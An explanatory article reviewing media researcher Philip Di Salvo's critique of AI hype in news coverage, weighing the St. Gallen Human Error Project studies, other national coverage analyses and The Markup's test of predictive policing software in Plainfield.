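# Philip Di Salvo on AI hype and how journalism reports on artificial intelligence

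## Who is Philip Di Salvo, and what is the argument about AI in the news?

Philip Di Salvo is a media researcher at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland who studies how journalists report on artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that news media give too much space to dramatic claims about AI's powers and too little to the ways existing systems fail the people they are used to judge. His argument is part of a wider scholarly debate about AI hype, here meaning claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence and attract attention, money or policy support. Much of the research behind his argument comes from the Human Error Project, a St. Gallen team led by the media scholar Veronica Barassi.

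Di Salvo is a senior researcher and lecturer at the University of St. Gallen. Di Salvo's earlier research was on whistleblowing and internet surveillance, and includes a 2018 doctorate on how newsrooms use encrypted platforms for leaks and two books in the same field. The university's profile also lists freelance technology reporting for *Wired*, Motherboard and the Swiss-Italian public broadcaster, so the criticism of AI coverage comes from within journalism.

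### The Human Error Project and its vocabulary

Barassi's team launched the project in 2020 to study disputes over algorithmic profiling, the use of automated systems to classify people or predict their behaviour from data about them. According to the Human Error Project's *Aim, Questions and Visions*, banks and insurers profile clients this way, employers profile applicants, and police and immigration officials use such systems in decisions about crime and asylum. Scharenberg and Di Salvo (2024) note in *Why AI bias is a systemic rather than a technological problem* that public administrations in Europe also use them to organise unemployment programmes and forecast exam grades.

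The team's concept of AI errors, or "the human error of AI", includes bias, because people build their own cultural assumptions into the systems they make, and inaccuracy, because the data come from everyday behaviour that is messy and out of context. It also includes what the team calls un-accountability, meaning predictions that nobody can explain or check. Including un-accountability stretches the word "error", because the concept would cover a bank's software that refused a loan correctly by the bank's own standard but left the applicant no way to find out why.

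"Bias" is also ambiguous. In statistics it means a deviation from some standard, and any program that classifies things depends on finding such deviations, many of them harmless. In *Bias and Discrimination in AI*, Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020) use "discrimination" for the unfair or unequal treatment of individuals because of certain characteristics, and they warn that its relationship with bias is not always clear. Barassi's team mostly means the harmful cases. The team also claims that AI errors are "not mere technical glitches" (University of St. Gallen's page for *Machines That Fail Us #1*, 2024), because they are connected to social problems older than the software.

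The team planned its research around three groups in Europe (journalists, civil society organisations and critical tech entrepreneurs), using methods that included 100 in-depth interviews. It chose Europe because most of the influential research and reporting came from the United States and dealt with American inequalities. According to the Human Error Project's page for *Machines That Fail Us*, Episode 2, Di Salvo has belonged to the project since 2022. He took on the work with journalists and hosted the podcast.

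In the study of news and technology, a frame is the angle from which a story presents a subject. It highlights some causes, actors and remedies and leaves out others. For example, a reporter can cover a police force's purchase of face recognition as a story about catching criminals, with the vendor and a senior officer as the likely sources. The reporter could instead write about someone the software misidentified, and would then be more likely to quote a lawyer and a regulator. A frame can therefore create hype even when every sentence in the story is true.

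Hype has competing definitions. Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin (2025), in *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism*, describe it as a wave of rising expectations, often followed by disappointment. The narrower definition given at the start requires comparing a claim with the evidence available when someone made it. The date of a claim therefore matters, because a prediction can be hype in one year and a fair description a few years later if the systems catch up with it.

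### The essay, step by step

Di Salvo set out the argument most fully in *There’s a Struggle over AI and Journalism Is at the Center*, a short essay on the project's website. It appears to date from late 2023, since it mentions "this year's" conference in September 2023, and it reads more like an introduction to a research programme than a study. Di Salvo begins with the lack of agreement about what AI is. Some people see it as applied statistics "on steroids" and others as a digital overlord in the making. How people ought to live with the technology depends on which description they accept, and Di Salvo thinks society is still negotiating this piece by piece.

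In Di Salvo's account, two groups dominate the negotiation. Tech entrepreneurs and policymakers tend to describe AI as an outside power able to transform or destroy the world. Di Salvo objects that such talk, including talk of superintelligence, hides harms that are already happening. Researchers and civil society organisations respond with cases of discrimination and failure. As an example, the essay cites an investigation in which The Markup, a US news outlet that specialises in algorithmic accountability, found that predictive policing systems were very bad at predicting crimes.

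These parties overlap. The Human Error Project itself studies *critical* tech entrepreneurs, and Barassi, writing for a London School of Economics blog, mentions new legislative frameworks among the responses to algorithmic injustice. Some entrepreneurs and policymakers therefore side with the critics. A reporter who quotes a company founder is not necessarily repeating the industry's story, so anyone measuring hype has to look at what the source said as well as who the source was.

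These accounts compete in journalism, where Di Salvo adds that outlets often favour sensational claims about AI's powers over discussion of its errors. The evidence comes from 520 European news articles that Barassi, Scharenberg, Poux-Berthe, Patra and Di Salvo studied. Barassi introduces the study in *AI Errors?*. Di Salvo also sees critical stories slowly becoming more common, and takes this as a sign that AI is beginning to face the same scrutiny as other forms of power.

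The essay then criticises Di Salvo's own discipline, journalism studies. At the Cardiff conference in September 2023, scholars presented many papers on AI, covering generative AI and news values, disinformation, the automation of news work and newsroom policies for AI tools. Di Salvo calls these questions crucial, but nearly all of them concern what AI will do to journalism. Di Salvo also wants an external view of how journalists position themselves in the struggle over AI, what they contribute to it and what assumptions they start from. The essay gives this as the reason for the team's interviews with European reporters who specialise in AI's failures.

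The complaint that the field looks inward was reasonably accurate in 2023, but it was not new. Lewis and colleagues trace the phrase "internalist tendencies" to a 2013 work by C. W. Anderson, a sociologist of news. *Advancing a Material and Epistemological Turn* (2026), a review of a decade of empirical work on AI in journalism, also concludes that approaches drawn from the sociology of news production can no longer address every aspect of AI. Because the review examines AI *in* journalism, it doesn't show how much research examines journalism *about* AI. Some research of that kind existed well before the essay. Patra, in *Reporting AI Errors?*, cites a 2018 Reuters Institute study on the prominence of industry voices, and by 2025 Lewis and colleagues could draw on new studies of AI coverage in China, Germany, Brazil, the Netherlands and the United States. The interviews Di Salvo proposed,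 which ask reporters about their own assumptions, fill a smaller gap than the essay implies.

### What coverage can change

The essay takes what Di Salvo calls a social constructivist perspective. In this view, people, rather than technical properties, settle a technology's place in society by arguing about what it is for, what counts as success, and who may use it and on whom. For example, whether a city's residents come to see face recognition as ordinary police equipment or as an intolerable intrusion depends partly on which description prevails, and the news is one of the main places where they encounter those descriptions.

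Di Salvo's colleagues explain the media's part in this in two ways that are not fully compatible. Barassi follows the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu in treating news media as the centre of symbolic power, with a large role in constructing people's sense of reality. Patra follows the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who sees the media more often as a space where people negotiate and contest meanings than as a force that imposes them. Di Salvo's essay relies on parts of both views. It describes journalism as the "site" of the struggle, but its criticism of sensational coverage makes sense only if editors and reporters have some power over the result.

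The extent of that power is harder to judge. It is easiest to see in public expectations, since most people have no direct way to inspect a policing algorithm. Lewis and colleagues describe how expectations can give a technology legitimacy, which attracts investment and staff, and how the results then shape further expectations. They cite research at The Associated Press in which employees found it easier to win resources for a project once they had labelled it an AI project. In *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Hendrix (2026) describes the same loop on a larger scale, in which the trillions now going into AI both require hype and increase it.

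Adoption and law are plausible cases too. Barassi reports that resistance to face recognition in public spaces led to legislative responses in some places, and press attention is one likely way that protest reaches legislators. However, in LSE's *Should you believe the AI hype?* (2026), Cristóbal Garibay-Petersen, Marta Lorimer and Bayar Menzat argue that public talk about AI has gone beyond what its technical specifications warrant, leaving less space for democratic control.

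None of this measures the effect of news coverage in particular. The article by Lewis and colleagues is a commentary, and its Associated Press example concerns talk inside a news organisation, not newspaper readers. Lewis and colleagues also concede that journalists in many countries have lost some of their power to set the public agenda. AI companies can also speak directly to investors and users. The safest version of Di Salvo's premise is that coverage is one of several influences on funding, adoption and law, and probably a stronger influence on what the public expects.

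News coverage cannot change what an existing AI system can do. A face recognition program misidentifies the same photographs whatever newspapers print about it. Publicity may bring its developers money to build a better one, or lead to a ban that ends the work, but those effects take time and depend on what developers and legislators do. Di Salvo's essay relies on this limit when he praises reporting on AI narratives "with weak ties with reality", because calling the ties weak assumes a reality apart from the narratives to check them against. If competing stories settled everything, readers would have no more reason to believe The Markup's finding than the vendor's brochure.

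### Will AI always be biased?

The essay's boldest sentence is about the technology. "AI is fallacious, biased and all but neutral and always will be," Di Salvo writes, especially when it reads people and their behaviour. ("All but neutral" evidently means anything but neutral.)

This claim is easy to defend if it means that no system will ever be neutral or free of error. Somebody has to choose the categories. Barassi, drawing on Kate Crawford's *The Atlas of AI*, gives the example of training data that divide the human body into male and female, adult and young. Such divisions reflect a view of the world, and more computing power does not remove it. Prediction is also limited, because two people with identical records may go on to do different things.

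Small error rates can also do great harm. Patra observes that 97% accuracy still leaves a 3% margin of error, and the problem is worse when the behaviour being predicted is rare. Suppose the police screen a million people, of whom 1,000 will commit a certain crime, with software that is right 97% of the time about offenders and non-offenders alike. It flags 970 offenders and 29,970 innocent people, so about 97% of its flags are wrong. With an error rate of 0.3%, it flags 997 offenders and 2,997 innocent people, so about three in four flags are still wrong.

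The same example shows that errors can shrink, so it would be a mistake to read the sentence as a forecast that they won't. Almost 27,000 fewer innocent people come under suspicion in the second case, which is a large improvement. Di Salvo gives no figures over time that would rule out such progress. One investigation of predictive policing can show that particular products failed at a particular time, but it is far too little evidence for "always".

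Later evidence does not close the gap. RNZ (2025) reported in *Artificial Intelligence not reliable news source, European media study says* that a European Broadcasting Union study found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers four AI assistants gave about the news. Three of the four gave the wrong name for the reigning Pope. The rate is strikingly high for two years after the essay, but the study tested chatbots on current affairs, not profiling, and only in their 2025 versions.

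The parts of the team's concept may change independently. Inaccuracy can fall as data and methods improve while un-accountability stays the same or grows, since a more accurate system is sometimes harder to explain. Even if AI errors have social causes, as the team claims, that does not make them permanent. A government can collect different data, give people a right of appeal or stop using the system. The Human Error Project describes AI systems more cautiously than Di Salvo does, as "often (if not always) somehow fallacious in reading humans".

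### Di Salvo's position since 2023

Di Salvo's later work makes the same argument about more kinds of AI. The 2024 article with Scharenberg was again about discrimination by automated systems. In the University of St. Gallen's video *How AI is Transforming Journalism* (2024), Di Salvo explained how newsrooms already use AI and what they stand to gain or lose. The podcast's second season went beyond profiling, with episodes on disinformation, hidden human labour, governance, art and the climate crisis, according to the Human Error Project's *Research Diary*.

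Di Salvo's most recent statement is *Turning OSINV inside the machine* (August 2026), a commentary on open-source investigation, or OSINV, which is reporting that builds evidence from publicly available data. *Turning OSINV inside the machine* presents four case studies and describes how reporters who used such data to document war crimes have begun to investigate the algorithms, bot networks and generative AI systems behind large-scale deception. Di Salvo trusts investigative reporters as he did in 2023, but the harm they investigate here is different. Profiling software that flags an innocent person has malfunctioned, whereas a text generator that produces convincing falsehoods for a propagandist has worked as its user wanted. The criticism that people overrate AI applies less to this second problem, which gets worse as the systems improve.

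In the 2023 essay, Di Salvo expected that superintelligence would most probably remain science fiction. It is unclear whether he still thinks so. His later work is about discrimination, newsrooms and deception, and there is no known retraction in English or Italian.

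## Does the evidence show that news coverage hypes AI?

Di Salvo bases the claim about sensational coverage on the St. Gallen team's study of 520 European news articles. Other researchers have examined AI news in Italy, the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, and they disagree about whether it amounts to hype. They disagree less than they appear to, because they are often testing different claims. There is good evidence that company sources are prominent in AI news, and that activists and people harmed by AI rarely appear in it. The evidence that the tone is too enthusiastic is mixed and varies greatly between newspapers. Whether reporters neglect important harms depends on which harms are meant.

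### The St. Gallen study

The researchers published the study in December 2022 as *AI Errors and the Profiling of Humans*. Barassi explains that they chose Germany, France and the UK because these are Europe's biggest economies and because the team could read the newspapers in their original languages. A conference abstract from October 2022, *AI errors, their human rights impacts and the role of mainstream media*, describes the sample in more detail. The researchers followed five national newspapers in each country, balanced across the political spectrum, and found articles by keyword search. They also read some articles from the United States, Switzerland and other European countries. Barassi dates the analysis from February 2020 to February 2022, but the abstract gives September 2020 as the start.

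The team used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how texts present people, causes and power. According to Patra, they wanted to bring out the contradictory narratives in the coverage. The method suits that purpose but is less suited to counting. The abstract's conclusions contain words like "often" and "a majority" where a statistical study would have percentages.

The team drew four conclusions. Journalists often wrote about AI errors with resignation, as if technological progress were inevitable. Most of the errors they reported involved AI misreading the human body or mind. Reporting differed between countries and across the political spectrum. Articles frequently treated the response to errors as a matter of policy and often left out civil society and grassroots organisations.

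Patra's later account, from 2023, has the finding closest to Di Salvo's claim. Patra found that journalists showed a "sensationalist fascination with the power of AI", wrote with awe and fear, and repeatedly compared machine errors with human ones. In Patra's view, they therefore paid little attention to structural injustice or human rights. But Patra also calls the coverage "a fertile ground for questioning" whether algorithms can understand human experience, and describes journalists exploring why human oversight matters. Di Salvo's one-sentence summary of the results mentions only the sensationalism, though this coverage sounds fairly critical.

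Health coverage is the clearest example. Barassi and Patra (2022), in *AI Errors in Health?*, conclude from the same 520 articles that journalists often took a "techno-solutionist" view, treating errors as faults for better technology to fix. They rarely connected the errors with older biases in medical science. If a diagnostic program missed heart disease in women, a techno-solutionist journalist would report that the developers were collecting more data. Barassi and Patra would want the journalist to also ask why doctors had studied the disease mainly in men.

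This complaint is more about explanation than hype. A reporter could describe the program's failure accurately and sceptically and still fall short of the standard. The standard also depends on Barassi and Patra's view that people must learn to live with AI errors rather than try to fix them. Someone who believes better data would prevent many of the missed diagnoses could reasonably think the developers' fix is the news.

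### What a sample of errors leaves out

The team selected articles that covered AI errors in human profiling, so the sample can show how journalists explain such errors but not what share of AI news mentions them. If the fifteen newspapers published 2,000 articles about AI in those two years, the 520 articles about errors would be roughly a quarter of the total, which would suggest that the press pays close attention to AI's failures. If they published 20,000, the share would be under 3%. Di Salvo compares sensational stories about AI's powers with realistic stories about its errors, but the sample includes only stories about errors.

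The sensationalism in the articles about errors does not necessarily mean that ordinary AI news is worse. Awe and fear may be typical of stories in which a machine misjudges a person, while most AI news consists of dull reports about products and earnings.

In *AI bias* (2024), Di Salvo and Scharenberg go further than the essay did. They write that "media hype and panic" notoriously dominate debates about AI and that the team's first report showed this, but a study of this design could not have shown it. The articles in the study also all predate the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, after which the volume of AI news rose steeply. The team's later conference work does not seem to cover the period after the launch either, since the title of Barassi and Di Salvo's *The Mediated Lives of AI errors* (2023) gives the period as 2020 to 2022.

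### Who gets into the story

Much of the case that industry leads AI coverage comes from a 2018 study of UK media led by J. Scott Brennen at the Reuters Institute, a centre for journalism research in Oxford. Rasmus Nielsen, then the institute's director, reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* (2024) that nearly 60% of the articles were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry also supplied 33% of the unique sources, almost twice as many as academia.

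Two-thirds of the sources thus came from outside industry. Companies had more influence over what became news than over who was quoted. If a reporter covers a product launch and calls two sceptical professors, most of the sources are independent, but the company has still chosen the subject and the day.

Some news stories also rely heavily on the companies they cover. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* describes a 1,500-word feature about Bakpax, an educational technology product, that *The New York Times* ran in December 2019. Almost all the sources were company spokespeople, and the reporter borrowed freely from the firm's publicity material.

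Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles about AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. About three-quarters of the articles (155) cited someone who worked for a company, and almost two-thirds (134) cited a researcher, engineer or other expert who did not. Politicians and government officials appeared in 35 articles, former company employees in 32 and activists in only eight. The former employees included Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired as co-lead of its ethical AI team after a dispute. Critics who had left technology companies seem to have had a better chance of appearing in these newspapers than activists who campaigned against them.

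Researchers agree most about the shortage of outside critics. Nielsen cites a Canadian team that found "very few critical voices" in established media. The Constructive Institute (2025), a Danish journalism organisation, examined 26 articles about AI in healthcare and noted that patients were largely missing. The sample is tiny, but patients are the people medical AI affects most directly.

The strongest version of the finding comes from Italy. In *La rappresentazione mediatica dell'IA in Italia*, Carrer and Chiusi (2026) studied 563 articles published between 1 May and 15 August 2024 in *Il Corriere della Sera*, *Il Sole 24 Ore*, *La Repubblica* and *Il Giornale*. They report that the articles included no voices from civil society or from people whom AI systems had wrongly affected or harmed. Stories about AI in business took the point of view of managers, never of staff.

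The timing makes this more surprising. The European Union gave final approval to its AI Act, the first law of its kind in the world, in May 2024. Some of the organisations that Di Salvo and Scharenberg's team interviewed had helped to close loopholes in it, so Italian reporters had an obvious reason to call such groups. But according to Carrer and Chiusi, the newspapers hardly debated the Act and mostly treated it as red tape or an obstacle to European innovators, while printing demands for unspecified "rules" on AI.

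Carrer and Chiusi worked for the Hermes Center, an Italian digital rights group, with support from Open Society Foundations. A civil society group has an interest in finding that newspapers ignore civil society. That would worry me more if the finding depended on interpretation, but anyone with the same articles can check whether a campaigner appears in them.

The sample has other limits. Carrer and Chiusi read only print editions, without supplements. They had planned to cover a full year but shortened the period because the newspapers' archives were hard to use. They read *La Repubblica* and *Il Giornale* on paper in libraries in Milan and Udine, which they admit raised the risk of missing articles. They also capped the two busiest newspapers at 212 articles each. *Il Corriere della Sera* reached about 200 in two months, while *Il Giornale* yielded 97 in three and a half. The four newspapers'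 articles therefore cover different periods, so comparisons between them are rough. A few missed articles could disprove a "total" absence of campaigners, but they would hardly change the overall findings.

### How enthusiastic is the tone?

Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies and found mostly positive evaluations of AI and an emphasis on economics. Nielsen, who cites the review, concludes that coverage often takes claims about AI at face value.

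Vicsek and colleagues found more cautious coverage. Three graduate students coded each article for whether benefits or costs were more prominent, and their agreement was high (generally above 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Benefits were more prominent in 46% of articles and costs in 37%. That small difference came from *The Wall Street Journal*, which supplied nearly half the sample and emphasised benefits in 58% of its articles. In the other two newspapers combined, costs were more prominent in 46% of articles and benefits in 34%.

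Only a few articles contained grandiose language, such as comparisons of AI with electricity or fire. It usually took up a sentence or two and came from people in the industry with a stake in the product. Disappointment was more common, as in a *New York Times* article that presented IBM's Watson system as a lesson in technological hubris.

Articles that used different kinds of sources also differed greatly in tone. Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether the people in an article had a stake in the AI product it discussed, counting university researchers who were developing the product as well as company staff.

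| Sources in the article | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, plus others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only people without a stake, or no sources | 41 | 12% | 71% |

These figures support the worry about industry sources, but they don't prove that the sources caused the tone. Reporters may choose sources to suit the story, calling developers about a clever new product or lawyers about wrongful arrests. Journalists can also resist their sources. In *The New York Times*, 38% of articles that cited only people with a stake still emphasised costs, compared with 7% of such articles in *The Wall Street Journal*.

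João Magalhães and Rik Smit also reject the claim that news coverage simply hypes AI. They studied *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the first ten months of ChatGPT. According to the University of Manchester's summary, *Less hype, more drama*, journalists were fascinated by systems like ChatGPT but also described power struggles among governments, companies, experts and citizens. The three newspapers shared the idea of "open-ended technological inevitability", which means that AI will certainly transform society, although nobody knows how.

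Magalhães still criticizes journalists, arguing that by presenting AI as inevitable they served the interests of Big Tech and gave too little space to people who call for radical resistance. The St. Gallen team had already noticed the same fatalism in Germany, France and the UK, and Carrer and Chiusi found Italian newspapers describing an unstoppable revolution. Whether this counts as hype depends on what a journalist calls inevitable. AI was likely to spread in general, and Magalhães concedes that the companies have the power to make their products hard to avoid. But a government can refuse to allow a particular use, such as face recognition in a railway station.

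### Why the results differ

Timing probably explains part of the gap between the American and Italian results. Vicsek and colleagues chose a quiet year when some commentators thought AI progress was slowing, between a peak in coverage in 2019 and the surge of 2023. Carrer and Chiusi chose a summer in the middle of the generative AI boom. But the studies also cover different countries, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of timing from that of country. Research on coverage since ChatGPT doesn't settle the question either. Vicsek and colleagues cite studies that found more emphasis on risks than before, but also one that found positive coverage still predominated.

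The type of newspaper also matters, as the figures for *The Wall Street Journal* show. But it cannot fully explain the Italian coverage, because an economic frame was prominent in all four newspapers, not only in the business daily *Il Sole 24 Ore*. Despite this shared frame, Carrer and Chiusi found contradictory opinions within single newspapers and a consistently more critical line in *La Repubblica*.

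The question is also hard to answer because researchers define hype differently. Vicsek and colleagues require both grand language and a rise in the amount of coverage, so by their definition a newspaper that printed the same number of extravagant articles about AI every year would not be hyping it. *AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Digital Journalism*, treats hype as a system embedded in journalistic norms, labour politics and the industry's rhetoric. This definition is so broad that even a cautious article could be part of the system, and it is hard to see what evidence would count against it.

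Classifying the articles is difficult under any definition. In *How Not to*, Kayser-Bril (2024) describes a failed attempt by AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, to analyse newspaper articles about AI with a large language model. Kayser-Bril thought the model was probably not to blame. The account still begins by asserting that many European outlets repeat Silicon Valley's story of an apocalyptic AI, which is the sort of claim the project might have tested if it had worked.

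A measure of tone also cannot show whether an article was right, because an enthusiastic report can be accurate and a gloomy one badly wrong. Some of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues read in 2021 and 2022 predicted that AI would advance in small, subtle steps. ChatGPT appeared within months, and that prediction poorly described the years that followed. A study that measures only hype will miss newspaper articles that mislead readers by underrating AI.

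### Which harms go unreported?

Over half of the American articles mentioned AI's shortcomings. This seems to contradict Di Salvo's complaint that the media obscure AI's errors, but many of these shortcomings were technical. A columnist who calls AI systems "clunky and erratic", for example, criticises them without telling readers about a person whom the police arrested because of a false match. A quarter of the articles mentioned bias, marginalisation or inequality, and a fifth mentioned surveillance or privacy. So elite American newspapers did cover these harms, although most articles left them out. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned mass job losses, a common topic in AI debates in the 2010s.

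Italian coverage looks worse on this point. Carrer and Chiusi found that newspapers usually illustrated benefits with specific products, often relying on the makers' claims, but presented risks as potential, philosophical or existential. The coverage included no accounts of abuse or bias in AI used for policing and national security. Copyright was the only risk that newspapers treated as a present and concrete harm, and it is one that affects newspapers themselves.

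Coverage of medical AI has been one-sided for longer. Frost and Carter state their main finding in the title of their paper, *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI rarely acknowledges ethical, legal, and social implications*. Together with the St. Gallen and Danish results, this finding suggests that health reporters have been especially ready to present AI as a solution.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorts English-language news from six countries using the MIT Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks that combines dozens of earlier classifications. Socioeconomic and environmental risks, which include inequality and poorer jobs, were the most prominent, though coverage differed markedly between countries. This counts against the view that the press ignores AI's social effects, but a count of mentions cannot show how well reporters explained them. Risks from the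 way people interact with AI, such as trusting a chatbot too much, received less attention. Overreliance hurts people who choose to use AI. It differs from the harms in Di Salvo's 2023 essay, such as profiling, which can hurt people who have never used an AI system.

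## What does Di Salvo think good reporting on AI looks like?

Di Salvo wants more reporters to test AI systems, and claims about them, against evidence. Di Salvo calls this specialism the critical AI beat (a beat is the subject a reporter covers regularly). Its reporters investigate AI systems that fail and "AI narratives with weak ties with reality". For example, they might use a welfare office's records to find out whom its fraud software wrongly accused, or check whether a product does what its advertising promises.

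Di Salvo describes the beat as a niche for experts, even within technology journalism. He gives no count, but later research suggests he was right. Fermiano and Goerg searched English-language news from August 2022 to July 2024 for *From Hype to Reality*, a study for the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that funds journalism. Compared with their baseline search, "Gaza", they found only 17% fewer stories containing "AI" and "technology", but 95% fewer containing "AI" and "bias", the most frequent of their accountability searches. Keyword counts are crude, since a story about a wrongful arrest may never use the word "bias", but vocabulary alone probably can't explain such a large gap.

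Di Salvo is right to compare the growing scrutiny of AI with scrutiny of other forms of power. Reporters have long examined police chiefs, ministers and banks because they make decisions that other people cannot easily refuse or appeal. When software shapes those decisions, reporters have the same reasons to examine whoever sold it and whoever bought it. But accountability also requires someone to answer, and in the case Di Salvo cites, the company never did.

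### Interviews with reporters on the beat

Di Salvo wanted to learn from the St. Gallen team's interviews how reporters who cover AI make sense of its errors, what they think about the wider issues, and how their own experiences shaped those views. The team does not seem to have published a full account of the interviews, and it has not said how many journalists took part or which countries they came from.

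Only preliminary results are public. The reporters regarded AI errors as "extremely real and significant" and as early signs of social struggles that journalists will have to cover later. This is unsurprising, since a reporter who thought AI's failures were trivial would probably have stopped covering them. It would be more useful to know how often a suspected failure turns out not to be one, or what editors do when a reporter asks for three months to check.

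### The Markup's test of crime prediction

Di Salvo's main example of the beat is The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), published jointly with *Wired*. The Markup's reporters tested software from Geolitica, a company called PredPol until 2021, in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. The software used past crime reports to mark about 80 boxes a day on a map, each roughly 500 feet square. For each box, it predicted a type of crime and the police shift during which it was likely to happen.

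The reporters explain their method in The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). They had 23,760 predictions for the period from 25 February to 18 December 2018, and the police gave them crime reports and records of where officers had gone. They removed the 129 predictions for places that officers had visited, because Geolitica maintained that a patrol could prevent the predicted crime. They counted each of the remaining 23,631 as correct if the police had a report of the predicted type of crime, box and shift. To be generous to the company, they enlarged the boxes to 600 feet.

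Fewer than 100 predictions were correct, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults (32 of 5,722 predictions) and 0.1% for burglaries.

These rates could never have been high, because Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the predicted types in the whole period. If every one had matched a separate prediction, the success rate would still have been about 1.4%, or somewhat more with overlapping boxes. The reporters also calculated the share of crimes that the software had predicted, which was 34 of the 336, or 10%. Both figures describe the same performance, but the reporters considered the success rate more useful because the company sold the software to tell officers where to go. An officer who followed the predictions would have made over 200 trips for each correct one.

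The Markup's remark that the software did only slightly better than darts thrown at a map has less support. The methodology describes no test against randomly placed boxes or a plain map of past crimes. Also, 18% of the predictions coincided with a reported crime of some type, so the software may have been fairly good at finding places with a lot of crime but bad at predicting which crime would happen there. Experienced officers could often find those places already, according to a 2019 thesis by Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, whose department had used the software.

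Many crimes also go unreported, so some predictions that looked wrong may have been right. But even if three times as many predictions had matched a crime, about 99% would still have been wrong. A more serious limit is that the test covers only one city. The Markup had predictions for 38 jurisdictions, but only Plainfield supplied enough patrol records.

Plainfield's police said they had never used the software to direct patrols. The contract listed a fee of $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for a second. Captain David Guarino told The Markup that the department could probably have put the money towards its summer mentoring programme for children.

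### The same story from the vendor's side

A reporter who relied on the company's own material would have written a very different article about Plainfield, most naturally one about a small city that had got ahead of crime. Geolitica's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant, Larry Brown, who described a robbery ten feet from a predicted spot and said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. PredPol's promotional slides cited randomised controlled trials in a respected statistics journal. Geolitica said in a 2021 press release that its product was helping to protect one in 30 people in the United States.

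Some published coverage came close to this. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported that PredPol was twice as accurate as maps of past crimes, "according to the company". The attribution is correct, but readers could not tell how accurate the maps were. Upturn's *What is the system trying to predict?* traces the claim to a 2015 study co-written by company executives, in which their model predicted 4.7% of crimes, compared with 2.1% for the existing method.

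The Markup's investigation does not disprove the company's claim, because software can be twice as accurate as the old method and still be wrong nearly every time. The Markup's figure of 10% is higher than the company's 4.7%, although the two figures cover different places and different numbers of boxes. But a police chief who was considering a $20,500 subscription could learn from the investigation what "twice as accurate" would mean on an ordinary shift.

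The press release also contained the start of a more critical story. Geolitica said in the release that the word "predictive" did not accurately describe its business and that some customers had turned the predictions off entirely. A reporter who compared this with the company's earlier advertising could have asked good questions two years before The Markup's test.

### Advice on sources

Di Salvo also makes the case for this kind of reporting as host of the podcast *Machines That Fail Us*. In April 2024 he interviewed Melissa Heikkilä, a senior reporter at *MIT Technology Review*, about covering AI. The episode page, the University of St. Gallen's *Machines That Fail Us #2* (2024), describes AI as surrounded by "both hype and fright" and calls for journalists to explain the technology's limits as well as its dangers.

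Heikkilä gives more detailed advice in *Why the Stories We Tell About AI Matter with Melissa Heikkilä*, an interview on another podcast, The Good Robot. She warns that reporters in a hurry easily accept a tech company's "ready-made narrative". She wants them to explain how a system works and to mention its flaws alongside its uses. She also wants to look more at surveillance and government uses of AI, which she thinks many people forgot about once ChatGPT became popular.

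Svea Eckert, a German technology journalist who is spending a year studying how her colleagues cover AI, suggests similar questions in the European Science-Media Hub's 2026 interview *Covering AI*. Which system is it? Who uses it, and with whose data? Who is accountable to whom? In Plainfield, a reporter who asked only who used the system would have had a story, because hardly anyone used it. Eckert also wants more reporting on the few companies that control chips and AI models, since she thinks they are often the source of both the hype and the talk of doom.

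Julia Angwin, who founded The Markup and later Proof News, asks reporters to name the kind of AI they mean. In *Proof News founder Julia Angwin on trust in journalism, the scientific method* (The Journalist's Resource), she compares calling every kind "AI" to calling trains, trucks and bicycles "transportation". A face recognition program estimates whether two photographs match, while a chatbot generates text, so a failure by one is poor evidence about the other. Proof News attaches an "ingredients label" to each story that lists its hypothesis, sample size and limitations.

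The podcast's guest list shows where else reporters might look for sources. According to the University of St. Gallen's *Machines that fail us*, Di Salvo has interviewed the head of AlgorithmWatch Switzerland, a researcher on the hidden labour behind AI and an MIT researcher on its environmental impact. It lists no guest as an employee of an AI company. Interviewing such people helps to correct coverage that companies dominate, but a reporter who called only them would rarely hear from anyone who had built the system being reported on.

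### Machines as actors

Heikkilä's strongest complaint is about anthropomorphism, describing a machine as if it had human thoughts, feelings or intentions. Her example is a journalist who writes that a chatbot told him to leave his wife. She calls this "free PR" for the company, because it makes the product sound cleverer than it is and replaces an explanation of how the program generates text. She makes the same criticism in the BBC's *'Journalists are feeding the AI hype machine'*. Di Salvo has made no known statement on the subject, so the argument should be credited to Heikkilä and others.

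Such wording can also shift responsibility away from the people who make and use a system. "The algorithm refused her a loan" doesn't identify anyone a reporter could question. If the sentence is instead "the bank refused her a loan after its software gave her a low score", it names a bank that can explain or reverse the refusal, and it raises the question of who chose the cut-off score. Di Salvo sometimes uses the first kind of wording himself. The essay describes holding AI *systems* accountable, and the title *Machines That Fail Us* attributes the failures to machines, although the team argues that the errors are human.

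Eckert discusses a more extreme case. In 2026 a former Italian politician published an interview in *Corriere della Sera* with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, and asked about its childhood, its desires and its relationship to God and death. Eckert calls this a "journalistic trap" because the format treats the system as if it had inner experience, a claim that would need extraordinary evidence. She would rather ask why the model produces such answers, who built it and for what purpose.

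Cautious wording can mislead too. Heikkilä's point that a chatbot is "just generating text" was a useful warning in 2023, but that text can now be a working program or a command that another program carries out, so readers need to know what it does. When a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, an accurate report should describe both the behaviour and the people who deployed the system.

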